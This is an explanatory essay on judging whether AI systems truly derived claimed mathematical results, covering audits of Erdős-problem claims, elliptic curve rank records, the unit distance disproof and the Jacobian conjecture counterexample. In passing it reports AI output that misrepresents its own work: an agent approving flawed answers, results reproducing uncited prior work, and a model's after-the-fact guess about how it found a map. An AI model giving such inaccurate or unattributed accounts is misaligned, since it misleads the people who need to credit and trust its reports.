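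Design theorists call the 12 × 22 table a Hadamard 3-design. It has 132 1s, and a counting argument shows that this is the maximum. Twelve rows contain 220 sets of three, and each set can have 1s in common in at most two columns, which allows 440 occurrences. A column with six 1s accounts for 20 of them, so 22 such columns use all 440. Distributing the same number of 1s less evenly among the columns would require more than 440. Up to the order of its rows and columns, this design is the only table that reaches the maximum.

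Bhan and colleagues knew of no earlier lower bounds for these sizes, and a search of papers on Zarankiewicz numbers might well find none, but the best table was available under another name. The language models could have recalled the design or the trick of shifting squares, or they could have found the table by removing and adding 1s. Since the best 12 × 22 table is unique, a match with the classical design is not evidence for either explanation.

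### Enumerating first and proving afterwards

Enumeration can also be a deliberate step toward a proof. *Enumerate-Conjecture-Prove* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three stages. First, a language model writes a program that lists answers to small cases, with a limit of 60 seconds and 100 answers. Then a model looks for a pattern and proposes a general formula. Finally, another model tries to prove the formula in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

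The team tested the system on 3,431 competition problems. With GPT-4.1 mini, the share of correct formulas rose from 14.5 percent without enumeration to 45.1 percent with it. The final stage proved 25.0 percent of the problems, compared with 13.0 percent when the same prover received formulas the model had proposed without enumeration.

Recall probably does not explain the improvement. On 92 problems from after June 2024, which should be too recent for the model's training data, the number of correct formulas rose from 5 to 29. The size of the gain is less certain, because the team limited the model to 500 tokens of output, which leaves little room for reasoning without a program. With a higher limit, the model might have needed the program less.

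Because the stages are separate, an evaluator can see which small cases the program listed and whether the formula goes beyond them. MathConstruct's second brute-force agent also generalized from small cases, but its score did not distinguish a general rule from a successful search. A Lean proof establishes that the rule always holds, but the model may have recognized the formula from the listed cases instead of working it out. Sun and colleagues note that for hard olympiad problems, the number of possibilities grows so quickly that the program may produce too few cases to reveal a pattern.

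### Thirty-two independent points

In August 2026 an AI system broke a record for the rank of an elliptic curve, a problem that had interested number theorists for decades. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Its rational points are those whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. A line through two rational points meets the curve at a third, and reflecting that point across the horizontal axis gives another rational point. The rank is, roughly, the number of independent points needed to generate all the rational points this way, not counting points that only cycle through a finite set when the process is repeated.

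Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* sets the problem of finding a curve of rank at least 30. An answer consists of the curve's coefficients and the x-coordinates of 30 independent rational points. To illustrate the format, Epoch AI gives the curve y² = x³ + 1 with the x-coordinates 2, 0 and −1. These belong to rational points, but the points are not independent. The tangent at (2, 3) meets the curve again at (0, −1), whose reflection is (0, 1), and the line through (2, 3) and (0, 1) meets the curve again at (−1, 0). All three points are therefore multiples of (2, 3), which has only finitely many multiples, and the curve has rank 0. The verifier has to test whether the points are independent as well as whether they lie on the curve.

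Noam Elkies had set the record of 28 in 2006. According to Quanta Magazine's 2024 account of the next record, he sliced a geometric object called a K3 surface into infinitely many curves, each with a rank of at least 17, and searched among them for curves of unusually high rank. Elkies and Klagsbrun describe the search technique in *New rank records for elliptic curves having rational torsion* (2020) and credit it to Mestre and Nagao. A quick test, which counts a curve's solutions modulo many primes, picks out curves likely to have a high rank, and a slower program then looks for additional points on them. In 2024 Elkies and Klagsbrun returned to the same surface and, according to the Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024), found a curve with 12 independent points beyond the guaranteed 17, for a total of 29.

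On August 20, 2026, a curve of rank at least 30 appeared on a public leaderboard, and one of rank at least 31 followed three days later. Epoch AI credits both to an internal version of Claude, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported in "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" that AI-assisted searches had reached rank 32 by November, still using the technique Elkies pioneered in 2006.

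Thirty-two independent points prove that a curve has rank at least 32, no matter who found them or how. If the curve was new, the system cannot have recalled it, but it may have recalled the method. Epoch AI had hoped that an AI solution would come from "a useful new idea", but the verifier could not test for one.

It is also unclear how much of the work the people did. Bischoff, in *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, reports that Alpöge and Howell used a relatively simple prompt but had extensive knowledge of the field. The German original, Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, leaves open how they prepared, including whether they used special system prompts or trained the model for the problem. A published record of the run would resolve much of this uncertainty.

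### Directing a search as an ability

These results took more than brute force. There are 2^264, or about 3 × 10^79, ways to fill a 12 × 22 table with 0s and 1s, far too many for a program to try blindly. Someone has to choose a promising family of candidates, a quick test and a way to improve near misses. As the search for Cole's factor showed, one or two known facts can make success far more likely. A system that supplies such facts when they are needed has done something useful, even if it recalled them.

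Mathematicians give people credit for this kind of work. Klagsbrun persuaded Elkies to resume the search by offering computing power and fast code, and mathematicians don't think less of their curve because a computer found the points. Elkies's technique had been available since 2006, yet the record rose only once in the following 18 years. It then rose three times between August and November 2026. One plausible explanation is that AI used the technique better, though more computing time or human effort could also explain some of the progress.

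An evaluator can measure the ability by changing only the model and keeping the problem, prompt, verifier and computing budget fixed. The comparison of cheap and expensive models on Nikodym sets is a small example. Success in such a test may not carry over to problems where partial progress is hard to score. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best with a smooth score that rises with small improvements, and sometimes does poorly without one.

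## Audits of AI answers to problems listed as open

Testing an AI on an open problem rules out recall and lookup of a finished solution only if the problem is actually unsolved. Evaluators usually know only that a problem is listed as unsolved, and such lists contain mistakes. Mathematicians who check AI answers to these problems often find that a solution had already been published.

Most of these audits concern Paul Erdős's problems. Thomas Bloom began collecting the problems on a website in 2023. By early 2026 the site listed 1,179, of which 483 were marked "solved".

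### Old solutions announced as new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Bloom called the announcement a "dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on the website means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* adds that OpenAI claimed progress on 11 other problems, and that Weil's colleague Sébastien Bubeck backed away from the claim and deleted the original post.

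Finding forgotten papers was useful work, and the solutions in them may all have been correct. Weil's mistake was to present lookup as derivation.

Two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake two months later. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that Barreto posted a GPT-5.2 proof for problem 333 on Christmas morning, believing this was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

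### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Barreto later helped with a much larger audit, reported by Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they gave all 700 problems then marked as open on Bloom's site to Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think. One component of Aletheia judges whether its draft answers are correct, and mathematicians graded the answers that passed.

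| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could definitely grade | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 4 |

The other 137 gradable answers had fundamental flaws, so Aletheia had wrongly approved more than two-thirds of the gradable answers. Nobody graded its work on the remaining 488 problems, where it may have rejected correct answers.

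Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to pose. Usually Aletheia had used a legitimate but unintended meaning of a technical term, because the team had not given it the definitions on Bloom's site. In other cases the site or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. Bloom's site copied problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős's wording was flawed. A verifier cannot catch this kind of error, because it tests an answer against the problem as stated.

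Graders sometimes disagreed even about whether an answer was technically correct. The answer to problem 1051 relied at one point on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". Of the five mathematicians who graded it, four accepted the step and one rejected it as too vague. They still disagreed after a debate, so the team published the answer from another run instead.

The slowest part of the audit was finding out whether the solutions already existed and whether they addressed the intended problems.

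### A shrinking number of new results

Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 answers into four classes:

| Class | Problems | What Aletheia did |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | 652, 1051 | Gave the first known solution |
| Partial AI solution | 654, 1040 | Gave the first known answer to one part of the problem |
| Independent rediscovery | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | Gave a solution, for which people later found an earlier source |
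| Literature identification | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | Identified an existing solution in the literature |

Only the last class indicates much about how Aletheia reached an answer, because there it openly relied on a published solution. An answer moves from the first or second class to the third when an auditor finds an earlier source, even though the run itself has not changed.

The team at one point counted nine new results. Literature searches and outside experts reduced the number to five in the first public version of the paper. One of the five was problem 935, which the team classed as a partial solution because Aletheia had answered the second of its three questions. Wouter van Doorn, a prolific contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that this question is almost identical to one in problem 367, where van Doorn had posted the same construction in November 2025. In the version of February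 5, 2026, the team moved problem 935 to the rediscoveries, which left four new results, and none of the reductions came from a mathematical error.

The number of solutions counted as novel may fall again. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, and consider it plausible that people had already found the remaining solutions but did not think them worth publishing. Their experts think that none of the four would make a research paper on its own, and that some are student exercises given the existing literature.

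Aletheia's answer to one part of Problem 1040 is simple. The problem concerns polynomials with leading coefficient 1 whose zeros all lie in a given set F of points in the plane. Each polynomial has absolute value below 1 on some region, and μ(F) is the greatest lower bound on the areas of these regions. The part Aletheia answered is whether μ(F) depends only on the transfinite diameter of F, a standard measure of a set's size. Aletheia answered no by constructing two sets that both have transfinite diameter zero but have different values of μ.

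The first set consists of 0 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Every point inside the circle with center 1/2 and radius 1/2 is less than 1 away from all of them, so every allowed polynomial has absolute value below 1 throughout the circle. The area where the absolute value is below 1 is therefore at least π/4, or about 0.79. The second set adds a copy of the first shifted by a distance R. For R = 10, the polynomial z(z − 10) has absolute value below 1 only near 0 and 10, on a total area of at most 2π/96, or about 0.07.

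Somebody may well have used a similar pair of sets as an example without mentioning Erdős, and that example would be very hard to find. Feng and colleagues cite such a case for problem 707. Marshall Hall published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

### Equal products in problem 397

The central binomial coefficient C_n is the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n. The first six are 2, 6, 20, 70, 252 and 924. Problem 397 asks whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of these coefficients equal, if no coefficient appears more than once. Aletheia answered no. For every k ≥ 3, these two sets of indices give equal products:

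{k, 2k − 2, 8k² − 8k + 2} and {k − 1, 2k, 8k² − 8k + 1}

For k = 3 the sets are {3, 4, 50} and {2, 6, 49}. Although C_50 has 30 digits, it is easy to check the products by hand, because consecutive coefficients have a simple ratio:

C_n / C_(n−1) = 2(2n − 1)/n = 4 − 2/n

C_50 is therefore 3.96 times C_49. The product of the other two coefficients is 20 × 70 = 1,400 in the first set and 6 × 924 = 5,544 in the second. Since 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544, the full products of the two sets are equal.

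The same ratio proves the general case. Without their largest members, the two sets give products that differ by the factor

(C_(k−1) × C_(2k)) / (C_k × C_(2k−2)) = (4k − 1)(4k − 3)/(2k − 1)² = 4 − 1/(2k − 1)²

The largest members have to make up this factor. If they are n and n − 1, they contribute 4 − 2/n, which is the right amount exactly when n = 2(2k − 1)² = 8k² − 8k + 2. The case k = 2 does not count because the first set would contain 2 twice.

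This calculation also shows how someone could derive the construction, since choosing the four smaller indices leaves only one possible value of n. A program could also find the match for k = 3 by computing the products for all 19,600 sets of three numbers up to 50. Extending the search to 98 would find the next match, {4, 6, 98} and {3, 8, 97}.

Recall is also possible. After Aletheia's run, other people found the same counterexample using GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic. People noticed only later that the problem was essentially a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A poster on a forum page about the test had called the question "too easy".

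The agreement between the two AI efforts is only modest evidence of recall, because any solver who starts with the same four indices arrives at the same construction. Feng and colleagues concluded from the case that an open Erdős problem can be completely elementary.

### What Aletheia's logs ruled out

The team searched Aletheia's logs for signs that it had taken its rediscoveries directly from earlier solutions, and found none. They stress that a solution could still have reached the model through its training or an intermediate source. This possibility is more serious for some problems than for others.

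Problem 659 asks for arrangements of n points with few different distances overall, in which any four points still determine at least three. Aletheia used a slanted grid whose points are m(1, 0) + k(1/2, √7/2) for whole numbers m and k. The squared distances are whole numbers of the form m² + mk + 2k², which are rare enough to satisfy the first condition. The grid satisfies the second because four points with only two distances must form a square, contain an equilateral triangle, or be four corners of a regular pentagon, and none of these fits on the grid. The pentagon's corners don't fit because the ratio of their squared distances is irrational.

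Adam Sheffer had published essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post, based on work with Ben Lund. Aletheia did not open the post during its run. The post omits the pentagon case, so it could not have given Aletheia a complete solution to copy, but Aletheia might have recalled the main idea from training and supplied the missing case itself.

The evidence for recall is stronger for problem 1089, which concerns the number of points in d-dimensional space needed to guarantee at least n different distances. Erdős asked whether this number, divided by d^(n−1), approaches a limit as d grows. Aletheia showed that for n ≥ 2 the limit is 1/(n − 1)!. For the lower bound, it used all lists of d + 1 zeros and ones that contain exactly n − 1 ones. These points lie in a d-dimensional space and have at most n − 1 different distances. For example, when d = 3 and n = 3, they are the six corners of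 an octahedron, which have only two distances, √2 and 2. For the upper bound, Aletheia cited a theorem by Bannai, Bannai and Stanton.

A remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai had already answered the question, though they seem not to have known that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia never opened that paper but repeatedly mentioned its sequel, the source of the cited theorem. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely a case of "subconscious plagiarism", their term for reproducing knowledge from training without attribution. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the construction is also simple enough that Aletheia could have derived it.

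Aletheia is very unlikely to have looked up or recalled the earlier source for problem 935. The logs show that it did not open the page with van Doorn's comment. The comment appeared only 12 days before the experiment began, so it was newer than the model's training data.

The problem concerns runs of consecutive numbers that contain many repeated prime factors. Aletheia started from the equation x² − 8y² = 1, which has infinitely many whole-number solutions. Each solution makes 8y² and x² consecutive numbers in which every prime factor is repeated, such as 288 = 2⁵ × 3² and 289 = 17². Aletheia then showed that the next number, x² + 1, can be divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime. Feng and colleagues describe the argument as well known to experts and compare it to a graduate exercise, so Aletheia may have recalled the method even though it cannot have recalled van Doorn's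 comment.

### Whether rediscovery shows ability

Feng and colleagues give the earlier authors full credit for the rediscovered solutions, but keep these separate from literature identification because a rediscovery seems to show more about Aletheia's capabilities. This is right if the rediscovery was independent, since a published proof does not make a problem easier for a solver that has not encountered it.

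The evidence for independence is good in only one of the four cases:

| Problem | Earlier source | Could the source have been in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| 397 | Selection test, 2012 | Yes |
| 659 | Blog post, 2014 | Yes, but without one case |
| 935 | Website comment, November 2025 | Almost certainly not |
| 1089 | Remark in a paper, 1981 | Yes |

Aletheia's answer to Problem 935 is therefore evidence that it can assemble a graduate-level argument from standard parts. The other three answers may show the same ability, or Aletheia may have recalled them.

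The overall numbers also do not settle whether Aletheia recalled earlier solutions. Apart from the five literature identifications, it answered eight problems correctly, and four of them had earlier solutions. If an earlier solution did not affect its chances, we would expect about half of the 700 problems to have one. That seems high, and might suggest that training on earlier solutions helped. But with only eight answers, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share with earlier solutions runs from 16 to 84 percent. Easy problems are also more likely both to have an overlooked solution and to be solvable by an AI system, which would produce the same pattern without any recall.

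### Missing denominators

Aletheia's four new results are more informative because the team also reported the 700 attempts. Most announcements are less complete. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) complains that developers announce successes but not failures. They also often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and how much earlier literature had contaminated the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Tao cites the First Proof project, which uses unpublished research problems, as an example of better-controlled evidence.

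Aletheia produced apparently new results on 4 of 700 problems, or about 0.6 percent. On Tao's advice, the team emphasized the failures.

The number of problems counted as solved may also need correcting. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine formal statements came from seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of them. A computer had checked the formal proofs, so the disagreement was over what counts as solving a problem.

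Human help is harder to count. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each solution, and repeated this until one seemed to work.

Contamination is also a matter of degree. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range: at one extreme, the solution itself is in the training data, and toward the other, the model combines known results in a way that could count as legitimate research. GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to problems 401, 728 and 729 are somewhere in between. According to Feng and colleagues, nobody has found these solutions in the literature, but they appear to draw on earlier work by Carl Pomerance.

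More advanced results raise the same issue. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results from its model Astra on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the results relied on recent ideas without proper credit. One used an argument from a 2016 paper to improve a bound on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space. The other combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019 to answer a long-standing question about groups, a type of algebraic structure. OpenAI later corrected its description.

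The first-hand complaint *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* concludes from similar passages that an uncited paper "was surely used in training". That is likely, although a standard technique can lead different people to the same formulas. Training on the paper would mean that the model had recalled an important step, but the bound would still be new.

Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level and properly attributed talk about it. This would probably catch many missing citations, but it would not show how the model reached the result, because people can learn to explain a proof that a model recalled.

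Auditors also face a growing amount of work. The 372 solutions that OpenAI announced in October 2026 came in 722 papers, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The Aletheia paper had 24 authors and help from outside experts, but its team still had to reclassify one of 13 answers after publication. The success rate behind the October results can at least be roughly estimated, because OpenAI reportedly posed about 4,000 problems.

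### Disclosure and the unit distance result

The dispute over missing information was especially sharp after OpenAI's first major mathematical result. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, meaning that for every ε > 0 it is at most n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that an internal model had disproved this. The model constructed sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of n. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

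OpenAI described the system as a general-purpose model that it had tested on "a collection of Erdős problems", but did not say how many. It published a proof and an abridged version of the model's reasoning, but not the original output. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing and coauthor of recommendations on AI in mathematics, told the New York Times that the company had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing resources. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result. The paper lists only OpenAI as its author.

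*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by Alon, Bloom and seven other outside mathematicians, reports that the model produced the mathematics in a single attempt and that people then improved the presentation with OpenAI's tool Codex. Without the original output, outsiders cannot check how much those people changed.

OpenAI answered part of the criticism by rerunning its models on the problem with varying amounts of computation. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reads the published chart as showing that the internal model succeeded about half the time with the largest budget. The proof was therefore not one lucky result among thousands of comparable runs. But the success rate on this problem does not show how many other problems the model failed to solve.

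As far as anyone knows, there was no complete solution for the model to recall, but it did use known ideas. Erdős's best construction was a square grid, whose points correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers. The model replaced these numbers with more complicated number systems and let their degree, a measure of complexity, grow without limit. Alon and colleagues consider this last step novel but trace other important parts of the argument to existing work.

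The model used a weaker version of a published argument, which made its proof more complicated than necessary. This suggests that it did not simply copy those parts, since a system copying from the paper would probably have used the stronger version.

In the companion paper, Timothy Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by how much help an expert would need to find it. If the shortest sufficient hint is k bits long and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, where 2^k is the work of trying every possible hint of that length. For the unit distance problem, he suggests that useful hints would include looking for a counterexample, generalizing the best known construction, and using number systems of increasing degree in a particular way. He guesses that the full set of hints would be fairly short, but admits that this is speculation.

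A short hint can still be hard to find. Most experts believed the conjecture, so few tried to disprove it. Even fewer knew the relevant number theory. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Jacob Tsimerman as saying that AI systems can explore difficult approaches for longer than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed. Tsimerman had briefly considered a similar approach and given it up.

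Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, could also disprove the conjecture when given a small hint. If GPT-5.5 could not look up the proof, which was already online, this suggests that much of the difficulty lay in choosing the approach.

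## A case report: the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

OpenAI released at least an abridged version of its model's reasoning on the unit distance problem. Two months later, on July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X. He credited Claude Fable 5 but didn't explain how the counterexample was found. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* also reports that Alpöge used the model to approach the problem. Anyone can check the counterexample in a few minutes, but outsiders have had to guess how it was found from the formula and from what mathematicians already knew.

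### The conjecture and the map

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using a polynomial for each output. Its Jacobian determinant, computed from the polynomials' partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map has an inverse near that point. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse takes (x, y) to (x, y − x²).

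If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, its determinant must be a nonzero constant. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller raised in 1939, asserts the converse: every polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant has a polynomial inverse. Alpöge's map takes (x, y, z) to these three outputs:

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

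Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different inputs give the same output:

| x | y | z | (a, b, c) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| 1 | −3/2 | 13/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |
| −1 | 3/2 | 13/2 | (−1/4, 0, 0) |

No inverse could map one output back to three different inputs, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. Adding more variables and leaving them unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open.

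### Checking the determinant

Expanding the determinant by hand is tedious, but two abbreviations from Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, shorten the work. Write u for 1 + xy and g for 2 − 3xy − x²z. The map then satisfies

ax² = u² + u − gu³
bx = 4u + 2 − 3gu²
c = gx

Changing variables from (x, y, z) to (x, u, g) contributes a factor of −x³ to the determinant. The step from (x, u, g) to (a, b, c) contributes 2/x³, because all the terms containing u or g cancel. The product is −2. This calculation divides by x, but a polynomial that equals −2 wherever x is not zero must equal −2 everywhere.

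The same equations show that the three inputs are the only ones that lead to (−1/4, 0, 0). For c to be 0, either x or g must be 0. If x = 0, the outputs reduce to b = y and a = z + 4y², which gives the first input. If g = 0, then b = 0 requires u = −1/2, and a = −1/4 requires x² = 1, which gives the other two.

Computers confirmed the result almost immediately. Fortune (2026) reports that someone had verified it by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke in London the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the determinant is −2, that the three inputs share an output, and that the map has no polynomial inverse. The proof establishes beyond reasonable doubt that the map is a counterexample but, like multiplying out Cole's factors, does not show where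 it came from.

### What Fable could have recalled

No counterexample from before July 2026 is known. For many Erdős problems, that would be weak evidence that no solution had been published, since one might sit unnoticed in an old paper. But the Jacobian conjecture is much more famous, and a published counterexample would have been easy to confirm, so it is very unlikely that one was overlooked. This practically rules out recall or lookup of the finished map, though Fable may still have recalled or looked up an important ingredient.

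One suggested ingredient comes from rational maps, which can involve division and for which examples are easy to construct. The map from (x, y) to (x², y/(2x)) has determinant 1 but sends (x, y) and (−x, −y) to the same output. It does not refute the conjecture, because y/(2x) is not a polynomial. Vitushkin studied rational maps in *Evaluation of the Jacobian of a rational transformation of C^2* (1999).

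On Hacker News, j2kun quoted a shared conversation, held after the discovery, in which Claude said the seed was "almost certainly Vitushkin's old rational 'counterexample.'" Another commenter quoted a line, apparently from the same conversation, about admiring "something I did and can't remember doing". Claude's statement about the seed is therefore a guess based on the finished map, not a record of the original run.

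The guess is plausible, since Vitushkin's work was available in English and could easily have been in the training data. But a system would not have needed Vitushkin's work to find a rational map with constant determinant, as the example with y/(2x) shows. A commenter in the same discussion also pointed out that there is a considerable gap between a rational map in two dimensions and a polynomial one in three.

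Another possible source is a draft by Alexander Borisov, Ofer Gabber and Adrian Vasiu dated January 2025, about 17 months before Anthropic released Fable 5. After an AI-written note appeared on the website ulam.ai on July 20, 2026, Vasiu suggested that AI developers had trained their models on the draft. Vasiu says the note borrows the draft's notation and concepts. *The generalized Dixmier conjecture and the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture* (2026) lists the note as a verification of Alpöge's example.

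Even if Vasiu is right about the note, whatever system wrote it already had Alpöge's map to explain, so borrowing at that stage would not show that Fable used the draft to find the map. In September Alpöge conceded that the three mathematicians deserve credit to the extent that their approach is a plausible way to reach the counterexample, but he did not say there that Fable took this approach.

### Whether brute force could have found it

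Terence Tao argued in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. The map's largest component has degree seven, so the determinant of a comparable map could have degree up to 18. Every coefficient of the determinant except the constant one must be zero, which gives a system of equations in the map's coefficients. Tao compared the number of equations with the number of those coefficients.

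Tao gives 1,299 equations and 120 coefficients, but the correct figures are 1,329 and 360. A polynomial in three variables of degree at most 18 has 19 × 20 × 21 / 6 = 1,330 coefficients, which makes 1,329 equations. A polynomial of degree at most seven has 120 coefficients, and the map consists of three such polynomials. The corrected comparison still supports Tao's point. Even if every coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 6 × 10^171 maps to try.

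That rules out a blind search through all maps of degree seven. A sensible search would probably start with some restriction, and Alpöge's map has a symmetry that makes a very effective one. Dividing x by any nonzero number λ, while multiplying y by λ and z by λ², multiplies a by λ², b by λ and c by 1/λ. The variables therefore have weights −1, 1 and 2, and the outputs have weights 2, 1 and −1. Each term in an output must have the same weight as the output, which leaves few possibilities:

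| Output | Weight | Possible terms of degree at most seven | Number |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| a | 2 | y², xy³, x²y⁴, z, xyz, x²y²z, x³y³z, x²z², x³yz², x⁴z³ | 10 |
| b | 1 | y, xy², x²y³, x³y⁴, xz, x²yz, x³y²z, x³z², x⁴yz² | 9 |
| c | −1 | x, x²y, x³y², x⁴y³, x³z, x⁴yz, x⁵z² | 7 |

The determinant of any such map has weight 0, so all of its terms are products of powers of xy and x²z. There are 37 such products up to degree 18, including the constant. This reduces the problem from 1,329 equations in 360 unknowns to 36 equations in 26 unknowns. The equations still outnumber the unknowns, so a solution isn't guaranteed, but the cancellation is much less surprising than the original count suggests.

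Shaska (2026), in *Graded Keller maps and the Jacobian Conjecture*, also points out that once b and c are fixed, the equations for the coefficients of a are linear, so a computer can solve them quickly. A search program therefore only has to enumerate b and c.

Suppose the program also limits b to degree six and c to degree four, the degrees they have in Alpöge's map. Only x, x²y and x³z can then appear in c. If all three do, rescaling the variables and the output turns c into x + x²y + x³z. That leaves seven possible terms in b. The coefficient of y cannot be zero, because the determinant would then vanish at the origin, so the program can set it to 1. If the other six coefficients are whole numbers from −12 to 12, there are

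25⁶ = 244,140,625

candidates for b. For each one, the program has to solve 23 linear equations for the ten coefficients of a. At 10,000 candidates per second, it would finish in about seven hours. One of the candidates it would reach is

b = y − 8xy² + 4x²y³ + 9xz − 12x²yz + 4x³y²z

which leads to a rescaled version of Alpöge's map. The program would not even have to look for inputs that share an output. Every component of an invertible polynomial map is irreducible, meaning that it does not factor into simpler polynomials, but c = x(1 + xy + x²z) does. Any solution with a nonzero constant determinant is therefore a counterexample.

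This estimate takes its weights, degree limits and range of coefficients from the known answer. Someone without that answer would have had to try many other combinations, most of which would fail. Shaska's proof that weights all of one sign can never produce a counterexample would have narrowed the choice, but it appeared nine days after Alpöge's post. The calculation shows that a search restricted by symmetry is far smaller than a blind one, but it is not evidence that Fable or anyone else ran such a search.

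As with Cole's number, a little structure greatly improves the odds. If Fable did find the map this way, it combined search with a symmetry that someone or something had to choose first. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found that a few simple properties account for the terms that appear in the map, but they left the coefficients unexplained. Enumeration followed by linear algebra could have supplied those coefficients.

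### Explanations that came later

Mathematicians soon found reasons why the map works. Tao begins his explanation by multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q, both in two new variables s and t, to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors. Any one of them can be L, with the product of the other two as Q, so three pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic, apart from rescaling.

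If L and Q have no common root, we can still tell which root belongs to L after a small change in the cubic. Multiplication is then invertible near each pair even though it is three-to-one overall, which is what is required for a counterexample. Tao sets a quantity called the resultant to 1, which keeps L's root separate from Q's roots and fixes the scale of L and Q. Requiring the coefficient of s²t in the cubic to be 1 then reduces the problem to three dimensions.

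It remains to describe the allowed pairs with three unrestricted coordinates, using polynomials in both directions. This turns out to be possible, with L = xs + (1 + xy)t. Apart from constant factors, the three remaining coefficients of the cubic are Alpöge's a, b and c. The output (−1/4, 0, 0) corresponds to

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

The three inputs in Alpöge's post correspond to the three choices of L. The input with x = 0 gives L = t, the one with x = 1 gives L = s − t/2, and the one with x = −1 gives L = −(s + t/2).

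Tao worked out this explanation after the map was known and describes it as retroactive, although it makes the map look almost inevitable. He also has no completely satisfactory geometric reason why the three coordinates exist, so someone who started from the multiplication of polynomials would still have had to look for them without knowing whether they existed. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) reports that Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation, also found using AI, a day after Alpöge's announcement. An AI system can evidently explain the map once it has the formula, but this is a different task from finding the map.

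Gao derives the same map differently, following a geometric picture by David Speyer. Three tangent lines to a certain curve pass through a typical point of the plane, so a map that takes a tangent line and a position on it to the corresponding point is three-to-one. Its Jacobian determinant is not constant, but changes of variable that multiply and divide by powers of the coordinates cancel the non-constant factor.

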